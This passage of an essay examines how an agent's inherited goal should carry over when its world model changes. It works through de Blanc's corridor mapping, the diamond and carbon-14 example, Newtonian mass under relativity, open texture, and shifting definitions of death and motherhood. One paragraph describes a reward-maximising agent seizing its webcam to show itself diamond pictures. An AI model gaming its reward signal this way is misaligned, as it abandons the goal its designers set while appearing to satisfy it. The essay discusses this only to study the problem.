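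A constraint on the average only weakly constrains the value of unfamiliar cases. Suppose the agent thinks that 1% of the situations in a cell are of an unfamiliar kind. If it raises its estimate of the value of the familiar 99% by 0.01, it has to lower its estimate for the rest by 0.99 to keep the average the same. If it had given the unfamiliar kind zero probability, that kind would not affect the average and could have any value. The middle position therefore resembles the pullback only when the agent is very sure what the familiar part is worth and gives the unfamiliar part a non-negligible probability.

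London and Mohseni also give a reason to think the loss of agreement can come with a benefit. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent that thinks the parts may differ in value can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker argue over a rare orange until they notice that "divide the orange" covers several possible divisions. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want suits both better than the compromise they had in mind.

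The arborist can find out what the parts are worth by asking herself what she wants the orange for. An agent with an inherited goal cannot do this, because it knows that somebody wanted the orange but may not know why.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

The pullback needs a map from new states to old ones. When the new model only adds a feature, the map is obvious, since the agent can ignore the feature, but it is much less obvious when the old model was wrong. De Blanc, who named the problem of ontological crises, proposed a way to compute the map from the structure of the two models.

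In his setting, each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table gives the probability of each next state, and another table shows what the agent will observe in each state. The map φ takes a new state and returns probabilities over the old states. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is *U* ∘ φ, which gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

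To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that lets either model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the prediction back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for both states and observations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the maps that minimize the total. The method does not use the states' names. If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match up their corresponding states.

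His test case is a robot-like agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc ran a simple search program ten times from random starting points. The runs got stuck at several different solutions. In the best one, the right end of the new corridor maps to the right end of the old one with probability 1, to three significant figures, and the left end maps to the left end. The places next to the ends map to the old places next to the same ends. The middle place has no obvious counterpart, and it maps to the old second place with probability 0.503 and the old third place with probability 0.496. The agent's translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and everywhere else 0, as most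 people would expect.

Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third place from the left in the old corridor, which was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. The same map gives the fourth place of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle place 0.496, so the agent will go to the fourth place. That is right if the person who set the goal wanted the agent one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end, perhaps because there is a power socket there.

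Even the original goal has a second reading. De Blanc mentions that the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected, although he thinks this stretches plausibility. The method selects the right end because standing there looks the same as before and the walls stop the agent in the same way. These are good reasons for matching two places in a model, but they bear on the goal only if the person cared about the end of the corridor itself.

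The partition argument also does not apply to the corridor. In a refinement, each new state falls inside a single old cell, but the middle place belongs about equally to two. The old model was wrong about the corridor's length, not just vague about it, so the 0.5 is a compromise between two old states, not a measure of the agent's uncertainty about its location.

Early readers doubted the method. One participant in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value changes if the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc himself had described the method as ad hoc and too demanding to compute for large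 models. At the end of his paper, he suggested the alternative of giving the agent one model, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and having the agent generalize to the others. This alternative poses the problem of the familiar cases and brings back the ambiguity that the map had removed.

### Keeping the goal in its old concepts

A defender of the pullback can argue that the agent would avoid the crisis if it built whatever models it needed for prediction but assigned value only in the concepts it started with. People arguably do this already, since a physicist who believes that a chair is mostly empty space still values it as something to sit on.

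The defence is strongest for an agent whose beliefs and goal share one vocabulary that it can never give up, because it has no second ontology to translate its goal into. If the vocabulary is rich enough, the agent will describe each new discovery in the old terms. If not, it will predict badly. Either way, its utility function applies as before.

However, the function may no longer match what its designers wanted. Suppose the agent describes the world as atoms that obey classical physics, but its observations turn out to obey quantum mechanics. It could explain them by assuming that a huge computer, built from classical atoms, is calculating what it sees. Its goal about atoms would then refer to the atoms in that imaginary computer, so the goal would be well defined but useless.

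Economists who study people who become aware of new possibilities often assume a milder form of stability. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that a key axiom in this literature keeps a person's attitudes to risk the same as her awareness grows, and that work on games with unawareness assumes this implicitly. The assumption is reasonable for gambles she already understood. Someone who prefers a certain £40 to an even chance of £100 need not change her mind when she hears of a new kind of investment. But the assumption does not determine how she should value an outcome that she used to lump together with another.

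Holtman's alternative, a goal defined by sensor readings, also survives every change of model. De Blanc considered this option for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which tries to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. He rejected it because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. In an example from the entry *ontology identification*, AIXI is supposed to make diamonds, but its goal is to see pictures of them, so it can build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

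Another approach states the goal as a description and has the agent look for whatever fits it in the model it has learned. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves, for a small example, that an agent with such a goal will not manipulate its own observations, even though it could. Its utility depends on a variable in its model of the environment, and manipulating the observations does not change that variable. However, the description may fit nothing in the learned model. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health, so the description contains an assumption about what the world is like, according to the paper. A description could also fit two variables equally well, and the agent would again have to choose between readings.

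### Does the single answer match the intention?

An inherited goal often extends correctly to unfamiliar cases. Suppose a charity whose goal is to feed hungry people learns about blood groups and finds that nobody it has fed had a certain very rare one. If the goal applied only to familiar cases, its interpretations would disagree about hungry people with that blood group, yet the charity should clearly feed them. The pullback, which applies the old goal in the new model by ignoring the added distinction, gives the right answer here. The strict version of the familiar-cases premise is therefore far too restrictive.

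Other distinctions are less clear. The entry *ontology identification* gives the example of programmers who define "diamond" for an AI system when they know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The system later learns that carbon atoms come in several kinds. Natural diamonds are almost entirely carbon-12 with about 1% carbon-13, so a mix of those two is familiar, but a crystal made of carbon-14 is not. It would have the structure of a diamond but would be radioactive and slowly turn into nitrogen. The pullback counts it as a diamond. It might satisfy a physicist who wanted the crystal structure, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted a ring.

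In each of these cases, we judge the pullback by asking why somebody had the goal. Blood groups are irrelevant to the reasons for feeding people, but radioactivity matters a lot when deciding whether to wear a stone. The map from new states to old ones contains no information about those reasons and reproduces the old boundaries wherever they fell.

For a learned goal, those boundaries can depend on the order in which the agent happened to learn things. Suppose two agents are trained on the same red cubes and blue eggs. The first starts out seeing only colour, forms the goal of collecting red things, and keeps that goal by pullback when it later learns to see texture and shape. The second starts out seeing only texture and ends up collecting smooth things. The two agents now have the same world model, but they disagree about every red furred cube. Each has a unique answer, and at most one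 of the two answers is what the trainer wanted.

The familiar cases and the current partition fix the agreement region, so the two agents would compute the same region if they went back to their training examples, whatever concepts they started with. Each agent's pullback is one of the admissible interpretations, so inside the region it gives the same answer as all the others, and using it there adds no risk. Outside the region, an agent that uses its pullback is relying on the concepts it happened to have first.

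The defender has a fair reply when a person wrote the goal. A trainer who says "collect red things" has chosen the word "red", and that choice is evidence that colour is what matters. De Blanc had this kind of case in mind, in which programmers design the first ontology and assign utilities to its states by hand. The strength of this evidence depends on what other words the trainer had. She probably meant red if she could see texture and shape and still said "red", but if colour was the only feature her software could record, she would have said "red" whatever she wanted.

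## What happened to scientific concepts when theories were refined?

Isaac Newton was in much the same position as the trainer whose software recorded only colour. He used the word "mass" for something that relativity later split into two quantities, and no measurement of his time could have shown which one he meant. In a case like this, we can write down the old concept and the later distinction exactly, and calculate how far the rival readings disagree.

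### Newton's "mass" in relativity

In Newton's mechanics, a body has the same mass for every observer, however fast it moves, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's special relativity, no quantity has both properties. A body's rest mass *m*, also called its proper mass, is the same for everyone. But its momentum is γ*mv*, where *v* is its speed relative to the observer, *c* is the speed of light and

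γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Anyone who wants momentum to remain mass times velocity has to call the product γ*m* the mass. This is the relativistic mass, and it grows with speed. Each quantity inherits some of what Newtonians believed:

| Newtonian belief | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Mass is the same for every observer | True | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
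| Two lumps that collide and stick keep their total mass | False | True |

The third belief fails for rest mass because the heat of the collision adds to the rest mass of the combined lump.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" "partially denoted proper mass and partially denoted relativistic mass", without definitely referring to either (quoted in Rivadulla, *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, 2004). On this view, a Newtonian statement is still plainly true if it is true on both readings, as "the Earth has more mass than the Moon" is.

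The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) lists Field's claim after a more sweeping one by W. V. Quine, that no fact decides whether a stranger's word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Quine's doubt extends to words in general, but it depends on readings that hardly anyone would act on. Field's claim applies only in some cases, and physicists have used both of the readings he had in mind.

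For a body with a rest mass of 1 kg, the two readings differ by these amounts:

| Speed | γ | Relativistic mass minus rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound | 1 + 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.5 nanograms |
| 0.1*c* | 1.00504 | 5.04 grams |
| 0.9*c* | 2.294 | 1.294 kilograms |

Strictly speaking, the readings agree only about a body at rest. To get a useful region of agreement we have to choose a tolerance. If we ignore differences smaller than a fraction ε of the rest mass, the readings agree up to the speed

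*v* = *c*√(1 − 1/(1 + ε)²)

which is close to *c*√(2ε) when ε is small. With a tolerance of 1%, they agree up to 0.14*c*, or about 42,000 km/s. With a tolerance of one part in a million, the limit is 424 km/s, which is still far faster than any planet moves. With one part in a trillion, it is 424 m/s. The region therefore shrinks when instruments improve, even if the theory stays the same.

Newtonians also thought of mass as a measure of how hard a body is to accelerate, but in relativity this depends on the direction of the acceleration relative to the body's motion. Rivadulla gives the force needed as γ³*ma* along the direction of motion and γ*ma* at right angles to it. At 0.9*c*, a 1 kg body is as hard to speed up as a 12 kg body would be in Newtonian mechanics, but only as hard to deflect as a 2.3 kg one. Physicists used to call these quantities "longitudinal" and "transverse" mass. The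 transverse mass is the same as the relativistic mass, but the longitudinal mass is a further reading. If we include it, the readings agree to within 1% only up to 0.081*c*, so the body moving at a tenth of light speed is no longer in the region where they agree.

### Did Newton mean rest mass all along?

The main reply to Field came in 1977, when John Earman and Arthur Fine argued that there was strong evidence that Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass and not to Field's other candidate. If they are right, an agent that cared about Newtonian mass has a goal with only one admissible reading, so the region of agreement covers every speed.

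Rivadulla defends the same conclusion from the structure of relativity. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about a body's energy *E* and its momentum *p*. But if each of them works out

*m* = √(*E*²/*c*² − *p*²)/*c*

they all get the same number, which is the rest mass. Momentum and energy grow with speed, so physicists don't need a second, growing mass to describe what happens. Rivadulla cites a letter of 1948 in which Einstein advised against speaking of the mass of a moving body because "no clear definition can be given" for it. The physicist Lev Okun reported in 1990 that most leading physics journals no longer used relativistic mass.

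This is a good argument about how physicists should talk now, but a weaker one about Newton. His followers relied on both the momentum formula and the constancy of mass. Later physicists had good reasons to keep the constancy and change the formula, but those reasons don't establish what the word referred to in 1687. Not everyone accepts them, either. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, calls the campaign against relativistic mass "inexplicable and worrisome". Petkov argues that mass measures a body's resistance to acceleration, and acceleration differs between observers, so mass must differ too.

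Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend rejected both readings. They held that the two theories are incommensurable, meaning that their concepts do not match up, and Feyerabend denied that even rest mass is the mass of classical physics. On their view, a goal stated in terms of Newtonian mass would have no interpretation in the new theory. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) applies this view to AI. It sorts changes of world model by difficulty and puts the move from Newton to Einstein in the hardest class because no rule connects the old concepts to the new ones.

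That seems too pessimistic about mass. The agent knows γ, so it can convert between the two successors and calculate the speeds at which it doesn't matter in practice which one its goal refers to. But it cannot calculate which one somebody wanted, and it would have the same problem even if the two theories matched up perfectly and only the goal were unclear.

### Diamond made of protons

In Yudkowsky's diamond example, used earlier to test the pullback, the term belongs to a goal from the start. The agent in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems to have a crisp definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the agent's original model, atoms are the basic objects. Each has an element number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to.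 The agent counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

Then the agent discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic object of type 6. Intuitively, the agent should now count nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody had proposed a formula for it, although de Blanc's map between two models was an attempt at something similar.

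An agent that applies its definition literally will find no diamonds in a world where carbon is made of smaller particles such as protons, because, as Arbital describes it, the agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. The programmers in the story gave the agent a definition but no examples. If they had included examples, such as the stones in a jeweller's window, the literal reading would not qualify as an interpretation, because it assigns zero value to familiar cases that would have a positive value.

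Suppose the agent solves this problem and counts nuclei with six protons. It still has to decide whether to count the unfamiliar carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. According to Arbital, we cannot guess what it would decide without knowing more about the agent.

The two readings may still lead to the same plan. Half of any sample of carbon-14 decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An atom counts toward the total only while it and its four neighbours are all still carbon, and the chance that all five survive those 5,700 years is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. A diamond made of carbon-14 would therefore lose about 97% of its value in that time, even on the reading that counts carbon-14. An agent that plans for the distant future should build with carbon-12 or carbon-13 on either reading.

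The measure of how much diamond there is can also become ambiguous. As long as all carbon atoms seemed alike, counting them and weighing them were equivalent. But a crystal of pure carbon-13 weighs about 8% more than a carbon-12 crystal with the same number of atoms. An agent with a limited supply of protons and neutrons would therefore get a higher count by making carbon-12, but about the same weight from either. The programmers happened to write "number of atoms", but they could just as easily have written "grams", because at the time they would have seen no difference.

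Arbital compares carbon-14 to a chimpanzee. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once they describe minds in terms of parts, they find that a chimpanzee has some of the parts, such as empathy and the ability to reason about means and ends, but not recursive language. Scientists could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions therefore decides how to treat chimpanzees, perhaps without noticing.

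An agent that is unsure could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If its idea of a programmer was also something made of basic carbon atoms, finding them raises the same problem. Arbital also predicts that this problem will arise well before any new physics, because an agent could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which would change its model just as much.

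### Waismann's cat and Waismann's gold

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts are open to surprises of this kind. An animal everyone has taken for a cat might grow to a gigantic size, or a metal might pass every chemical test for gold but give off a new sort of radiation. Waismann thought that existing usage does not settle whether the animal is still a cat or the metal is gold, and that no definition could exclude all such cases in advance. He called this "open texture".

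*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) says that Waismann was arguing against philosophers who hoped to translate statements about physical objects into statements about sense experience. If nobody can finish defining "gold", then checking that something is gold can't be finished either. J. L. Austin made a similar point about a goldfinch that suddenly explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thought we would not conclude that it had never been a goldfinch, because "we don't know what to say".

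Open texture is different from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people who know exactly how many grains are in a pile can still hesitate over whether it is a heap. A rule requiring, say, a thousand grains could fix this. "Gold" was not vague in this way in 1945, since chemists had no trouble identifying the samples they encountered. Waismann called open texture something like the possibility of vagueness, and said that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture.

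Ogleznev illustrates this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Officials could define "vehicle" more precisely as a mechanical device that carries people or goods, makes noise and pollutes the air. That would settle whether roller skates count. But it would also allow quiet electric cars into the park, so the officials would need another definition. Waismann thought this process would go on "without ever reaching a final stage". He made an exception for mathematics, where the definition of a natural number already covers every case.

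People who use a vague word already disagree about some cases they can describe. With an open-textured word, the region of agreement may cover every known case until a new one causes a dispute. So even if people agree about every known piece of gold, we can infer little about how they would classify a strange new one. But Waismann's argument shows only that we can never rule such cases out. It gives no reason to expect many of them, and his 1945 example of a gigantic cat is still hypothetical.

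His two examples also differ. Everyone could already describe a gigantic cat, so it is like Holtman's white cat, an unusual input that requires no new distinction. The gold example requires a refinement, because people must be able to detect the radiation before they can ask whether it matters.

Gold-198 is a real substance close to Waismann's gold. It has one more neutron than ordinary gold and is radioactive. Chemists define gold as the element with 79 protons, so for them gold-198 is gold. A central bank would treat it differently from ordinary gold, because more than four-fifths of a bar would turn into mercury within a week. The chemists' definition is precise, but a bank couldn't use it alone to decide what to keep in its vault.

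Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces open texture to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had been able to read, and argues that Wittgenstein handled it better. One complaint is that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters for goals because only doubt about meaning marks the edge of the region where interpretations agree. A jeweller who is unsure whether a ring is gold because she has not tested it can settle the matter with a test. If she has completed the tests and still cannot say, her doubt is about what counts as gold, and more testing will not help.

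Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann writes as if only definitions could draw a boundary, when people can also draw one in other ways, such as by pointing to samples. Ben-Yami further argues that Waismann is wrong to treat vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word, and wrong to explain open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The last criticism seems right, at least for the cat. The word "cat" has no rule for the gigantic animal until people decide what to call it, and the new boundary could then be perfectly sharp. These criticisms don't remove the gap that Waismann noticed, and Ben-Yami recommends keeping Wittgenstein's version of the concept of open texture.

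### Redefining a term and redirecting a goal

These concepts all became ambiguous in the same way. Certain properties had occurred together in every case people had met: constancy and the momentum formula, carbon's chemistry and stability, a cat's appearance and size. So people had never had to say which of the properties they meant.

Which successor gets the old name hardly matters for prediction. A physicist calculating the momentum of a 1 kg probe travelling at 0.9*c* can multiply its rest mass by velocity and γ, or its relativistic mass by velocity, and get the same number. If chemists stopped calling carbon-14 "carbon", they would have to rewrite some textbooks, but their experiments would give the same results. Scientists can even put off the decision, or use both definitions and convert between them.

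An agent with a goal cannot always do that. Suppose its goal is to deliver as much mass as possible to another star, and it can send either 2 kg at 10% of light speed or 1 kg at 90%. The heavier load is better by rest mass (2 kg to 1 kg), but the faster one is better by relativistic mass (2.29 kg to 2.01 kg). A formula for converting between the two measures won't settle which load to send, because the agent can launch only one.

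The agent also can't simply adopt the successor concept that scientists chose, because their reasons for choosing it have nothing to do with what the person who set the goal wanted. Physicists prefer rest mass because every observer gets the same value for it. Rest mass is also the right reading if she wanted raw material for a colony, but relativistic mass is the better guide if she wanted to deflect an asteroid, because the push depends on momentum.

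These cases don't show how often refinement splits a concept, because philosophers picked them for being troublesome. Other terms may have kept their reference when theories changed. Norton (2010) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that "temperature" did. Papineau (1996) holds in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that imprecise definitions do not normally leave a term's reference open.

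## What happened to death, parenthood and privacy when technology separated their parts?

"Dead", "mother" and "search" each once referred to several features that occurred together. New machines and procedures then produced cases with some of those features but not others. Physicists could keep both successors of Newton's "mass" and convert between them. Doctors and judges can't do this with these words, because people's rights depend on the answer and somebody may need it within the hour.

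### A beating heart and a dead brain

The brain stem drives breathing, breathing supplies the heart with oxygen, and the heart supplies the brain with blood. For most of history, a person who lost one of these functions soon lost the other two, so nobody had to decide which loss counted as death. In the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a patient breathing after the brain stem failed. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, traces what followed in the United States, where hospitals began to care for patients whose hearts still beat but whose brains had permanently stopped working.

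The question was urgent because doctors had to go on treating a living patient, while surgeons could take vital organs only from a dead one, a principle known as the dead donor rule. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. A patient met it by having no brain stem reflexes, no unaided breathing and a flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The committee's stated reasons for the change were that comatose patients were a heavy burden on their families, on hospitals and on people waiting for a bed, and that the old criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplant.

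These are reasons why it would be useful to count such patients as dead. They are not evidence about what people had meant by "dead" before ventilators existed, and philosophers spent the next decade looking for a better justification. Three main readings were in play:

| Patient | Death is the permanent loss of circulation | Death is the permanent loss of all brain function | Death is the permanent loss of consciousness |
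|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and talking | alive | alive | alive |
| Cold, without a pulse since yesterday | dead | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, heart beating, no brain function | alive | dead | dead |
| Breathing unaided, consciousness gone for good | alive | alive | dead |

Everyone still agreed about the first two patients, the only kinds that most people before 1950 would ever have met. The philosopher Robert Veatch defended the last column, arguing that consciousness is the essential feature of being human. At the other extreme, the neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued in 1979 that only the physical destruction of the whole brain was enough to establish death. They held that no one could ever prove that a brain that had merely stopped working had stopped for good, so they considered all comatose patients alive.

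Clinton recounts several replies to Veatch. Richard Roelofs objected to Veatch's account of what death is. He remarked that nobody doubts that a frog survives the loss of its brain tissue, and he could not see why people should be different. Elizabeth Linehan and Douglas Walton were worried about what doctors could know. Linehan argued that treating a living human as a corpse is worse than the reverse, and that nobody can be sure a partly working brain has no consciousness. Walton added that doctors were much more certain of their predictions when the whole brain had failed. A better test of consciousness might have satisfied Linehan and Walton, but it would not have changed Roelofs's mind.

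### A law with an "or" in it

In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall about a day earlier. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. Tucker would have counted as alive on the older reading of death, but the surgeons won in 1972 because the court accepted that he was already dead when they operated, since his brain had stopped working.

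Kansas passed the first statute to recognise brain death in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme, and other states followed with different wording. By 1980 a patient could in principle be dead in one state and alive in the next. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law published that year, was meant to end these differences. Under the Act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". By Clinton's count, thirty-seven states now have it.

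The drafters chose not to explain how the two conditions are related. A presidential commission said in 1981 that philosophical refinement beyond a certain point might be unnecessary, and Clinton shows that its members feared losing support for the law if they attempted it. The neurologist James Bernat and two co-authors objected that a standard of death has to work in every case. They proposed a law that defined all death as brain death. A doctor could use a stopped heart as evidence of brain death, but only when no machine was supporting the patient.

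The commission joined its two criteria for death with an "or", so people who disagree about the nature of death can sign the same certificate. The hospital policy of treating pain first is similar, because it works on more than one reading of "comfort". The need to agree on a definition had already eased somewhat in 1976, when the courts decided in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan that a family could have life support withdrawn from a patient who was still alive. After that, a doctor could switch off a comatose patient's ventilator without declaring the patient dead. People with rival definitions could therefore agree about switching off the ventilator, but they could not agree in the same way about removing a heart.

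### The failed revision of 2020 to 2023

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the Act, began revising it in 2020 with more than a hundred invited experts and advocates. In autumn 2023 the commission suspended the work indefinitely. According to an article in Scientific American, it feared that views about death were too diverse for states to adopt the result. In *By Statute or by Common Law?*, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who led the drafting committee, describe the pause more hopefully as time for democratic deliberation to continue.

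Some of the trouble came from closer examination of the kind of patients that doctors had, for decades, been declaring dead. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, about half of them still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps to control how concentrated their urine is. Doctors do not check for this in the standard tests. Losing "all functions of the entire brain" had seemed to be the same as losing all the functions that doctors test, but the patients with a working hypothalamus have lost only the tested functions.

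One group of experts proposed changing the law to match the tests, so that a working hypothalamus would not prevent a declaration of death. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that another group wanted to define this kind of death as the loss of the capacity for consciousness, the ability to breathe unaided and brain stem reflexes. Opponents thought such changes would redefine living people as dead. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* called a similar wording "a travesty of law and common sense", because a person in a coma has brain activity.

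A second discovery did more damage by undercutting the case for the 1980 law, which had rested on the belief that the brain holds the body together, so that a body whose brain has died will soon fail whatever doctors do. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, it became clear during the revision that this belief is false and that the body can live on for years. The commentary attributes the deadlock to this finding, while Clinton gives more weight to disagreements about principle that the 1980 drafters had left unresolved. Both explanations can be right, because while people believed that the body always died within days of the brain, the disagreement concerned only those few days and they could leave it alone.

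The best-known example is Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old whom California doctors declared brain dead in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people refuse a brain-based declaration of death on religious grounds. *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes this exception as the most notable departure from the Uniform Determination of Death Act. She stayed on a ventilator there for more than four years and went through puberty, which requires a working hypothalamus. California certified her death in 2013 and New Jersey in 2018.

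Such cases are rare. Thumma and colleagues report that doctors use brain-based criteria in fewer than one in two hundred American deaths, and in about one in fifty hospital deaths. By that measure, doctors still determine more than 99% of deaths as they did before the ventilator. But the figure leaves out a newer dispute over organ donors whose hearts have stopped.

### Restarting the circulation of a donor

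Many organ donors die after their families decide to withdraw life support. When the heart stops, doctors wait some minutes to be sure it will not restart by itself, then declare death. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then use a pump to send warm, oxygenated blood through the donor's organs to keep them in good condition. They first close off the vessels to the head so that none of this blood reaches the brain.

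NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) describes the dispute. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that a person is dead by the circulatory standard only if nobody will restart the circulation, and the surgeons do restart it. In her view, they take organs "from people who are no longer dead". Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the responsible federal agency, replies that the procedure is ethical, and safe if surgeons do it properly. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about twelve die every day for lack of one.

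Ross and Lynch could agree on every fact about a particular donor and still disagree. Ross thinks the restored circulation matters in itself, while defenders of the procedure think it matters only if blood reaches the brain. The section on the definition of death in HRSA's *Response to Questions from the Community* deals only with keeping blood out of the brain and watching for signs that some has got in. That addresses the concern of anyone who thinks death is a loss of brain function, but Ross's objection would stand even if no blood ever reached a donor's brain.

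Blood does sometimes reach the brain. OPTN's safety notice *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) reports verified but "extremely rare" cases, caused by unusual anatomy or a failed clamp. A later letter, HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, advised surgeons to cut the vessels to the head as well as closing them, so that stray blood drains away. It also warned them never to give the donor paralysing drugs, which could hide movement. Movement would be a sign of life, and a donor who shows any sign of life must go straight back to the doctors who had been treating him.

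The network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure on 6 November 2026, to take effect a month later. It requires surgeons to cut the vessels and recommends against paralysing drugs. The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan, who first told the government about cases of blood reaching the brain, told NPR that the policy adds little protection for donors, since most surgeons already cut the vessels.

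In Europe, transplant specialists have tried to settle how death should be defined. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries and counted a statement as agreed if at least 75% supported it. The experts agreed that death should be defined as the permanent absence of brain function, whether the cause is a brain injury or the end of the brain's blood supply. This is close to what Bernat, one of the co-authors, proposed in the 1980s. Under that definition, restarting a donor's circulation is acceptable as long as the brain gets no blood. The experts agreed much less on the practical details. More than four-fifths of them had published on organ donation or transplantation, so the survey is weak evidence of what doctors in general think, let alone families.

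The dispute is over whether "irreversible" means that a stopped heart cannot start again or that it will not. When nobody could restart a heart, both were true of the same people. Doctors can now restart many hearts that they rightly leave alone, and for those hearts only the second is true. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the choice between "irreversible" and "permanent" among the main questions for the drafters. Procaccio and colleagues chose "permanent", meaning that a function will not return by itself and that nobody will restore it. By this definition, a donor on the pump has permanently lost brain function but not circulation.

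This is awkward for the idea that refinement leaves familiar cases unchanged. In 1900, anyone whose heart had stopped for ten minutes was dead under every interpretation. The donor's heart has stopped for just as long, but interpretations disagree about whether the donor is dead. One can protect the idea by describing the old case more fully, as a stopped heart that nobody can restart. Interpretations still agree about that case, but a hospital with a pump no longer has any such patients.

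### The egg, the womb and the plan

Until doctors could fertilise an egg outside the body, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother. Roman lawyers had a maxim that the mother is always certain. In vitro fertilisation let one woman carry an embryo made from another's egg, and in 1993 the Supreme Court of California had to decide which of two such women was the mother.

*Johnson v. Calvert* concerned a boy, born in September 1990, whom two women claimed as their son. Crispina Calvert had lost her womb to surgery but still produced eggs, so she and her husband Mark agreed to pay Anna Johnson $10,000 to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm. Relations broke down during the pregnancy. A state law of 1975, written with children born outside marriage in mind, let a woman prove that she was a child's mother either by showing that she had given birth or by genetic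 evidence. Both women therefore had proof under the law, Johnson through birth and Calvert through genetics.

The court rejected the suggestion that the boy could have two mothers. It held that when the birth mother and the genetic mother are different women, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child to raise as her own, which was Calvert. The majority added that a woman who gives birth using a donated egg, intending to keep the child, is its mother. The same rule therefore favours the genetic mother in Calvert's case and the birth mother in egg donation.

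As an interpretation of the old concept of motherhood, "the woman who intended to raise the child" fails on familiar cases, because many women have had children they did not plan and no court had doubted that they were mothers. The court avoided this problem by using intention only to break a tie, when one woman had supplied the egg and another had given birth. If one woman has done both, she is the mother, whatever she intended. Justice Joyce Kennard dissented. She thought that the majority had undervalued pregnancy, and that a judge should ask which arrangement would be best for the child.

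The courts soon faced a case with no competing claims for the tie-breaker to settle. John and Luanne Buzzanca arranged for a surrogate to carry an embryo made from the egg and sperm of anonymous donors, then separated shortly before the birth. Luanne had neither given birth nor supplied the egg, and the surrogate did not want the child. The trial judge concluded that the girl had no legal parents. In 1998 an appeal court ruled that the Buzzancas were her parents because they had arranged the pregnancy. In 2005 the state's Supreme Court ruled that both women in a lesbian couple were the parents of twins whom one had borne from the other's eggs. The court would no longer insist on a single mother when two women had planned to bring up the children together.

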